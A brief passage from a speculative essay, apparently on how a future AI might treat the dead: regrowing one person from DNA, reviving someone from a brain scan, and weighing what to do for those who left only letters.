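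That is already true of Samuel, and it may be nearly true of someone who dies in 2090 with a complete brain scan on file. An AI does not have to treat all the dead alike. It could grow Samuel from his DNA, wake the scanned person directly, and give the remaining computing power to new people. It could decide separately what, if anything, to do about the many adults like Edith who left a few letters and had a terrible illness.
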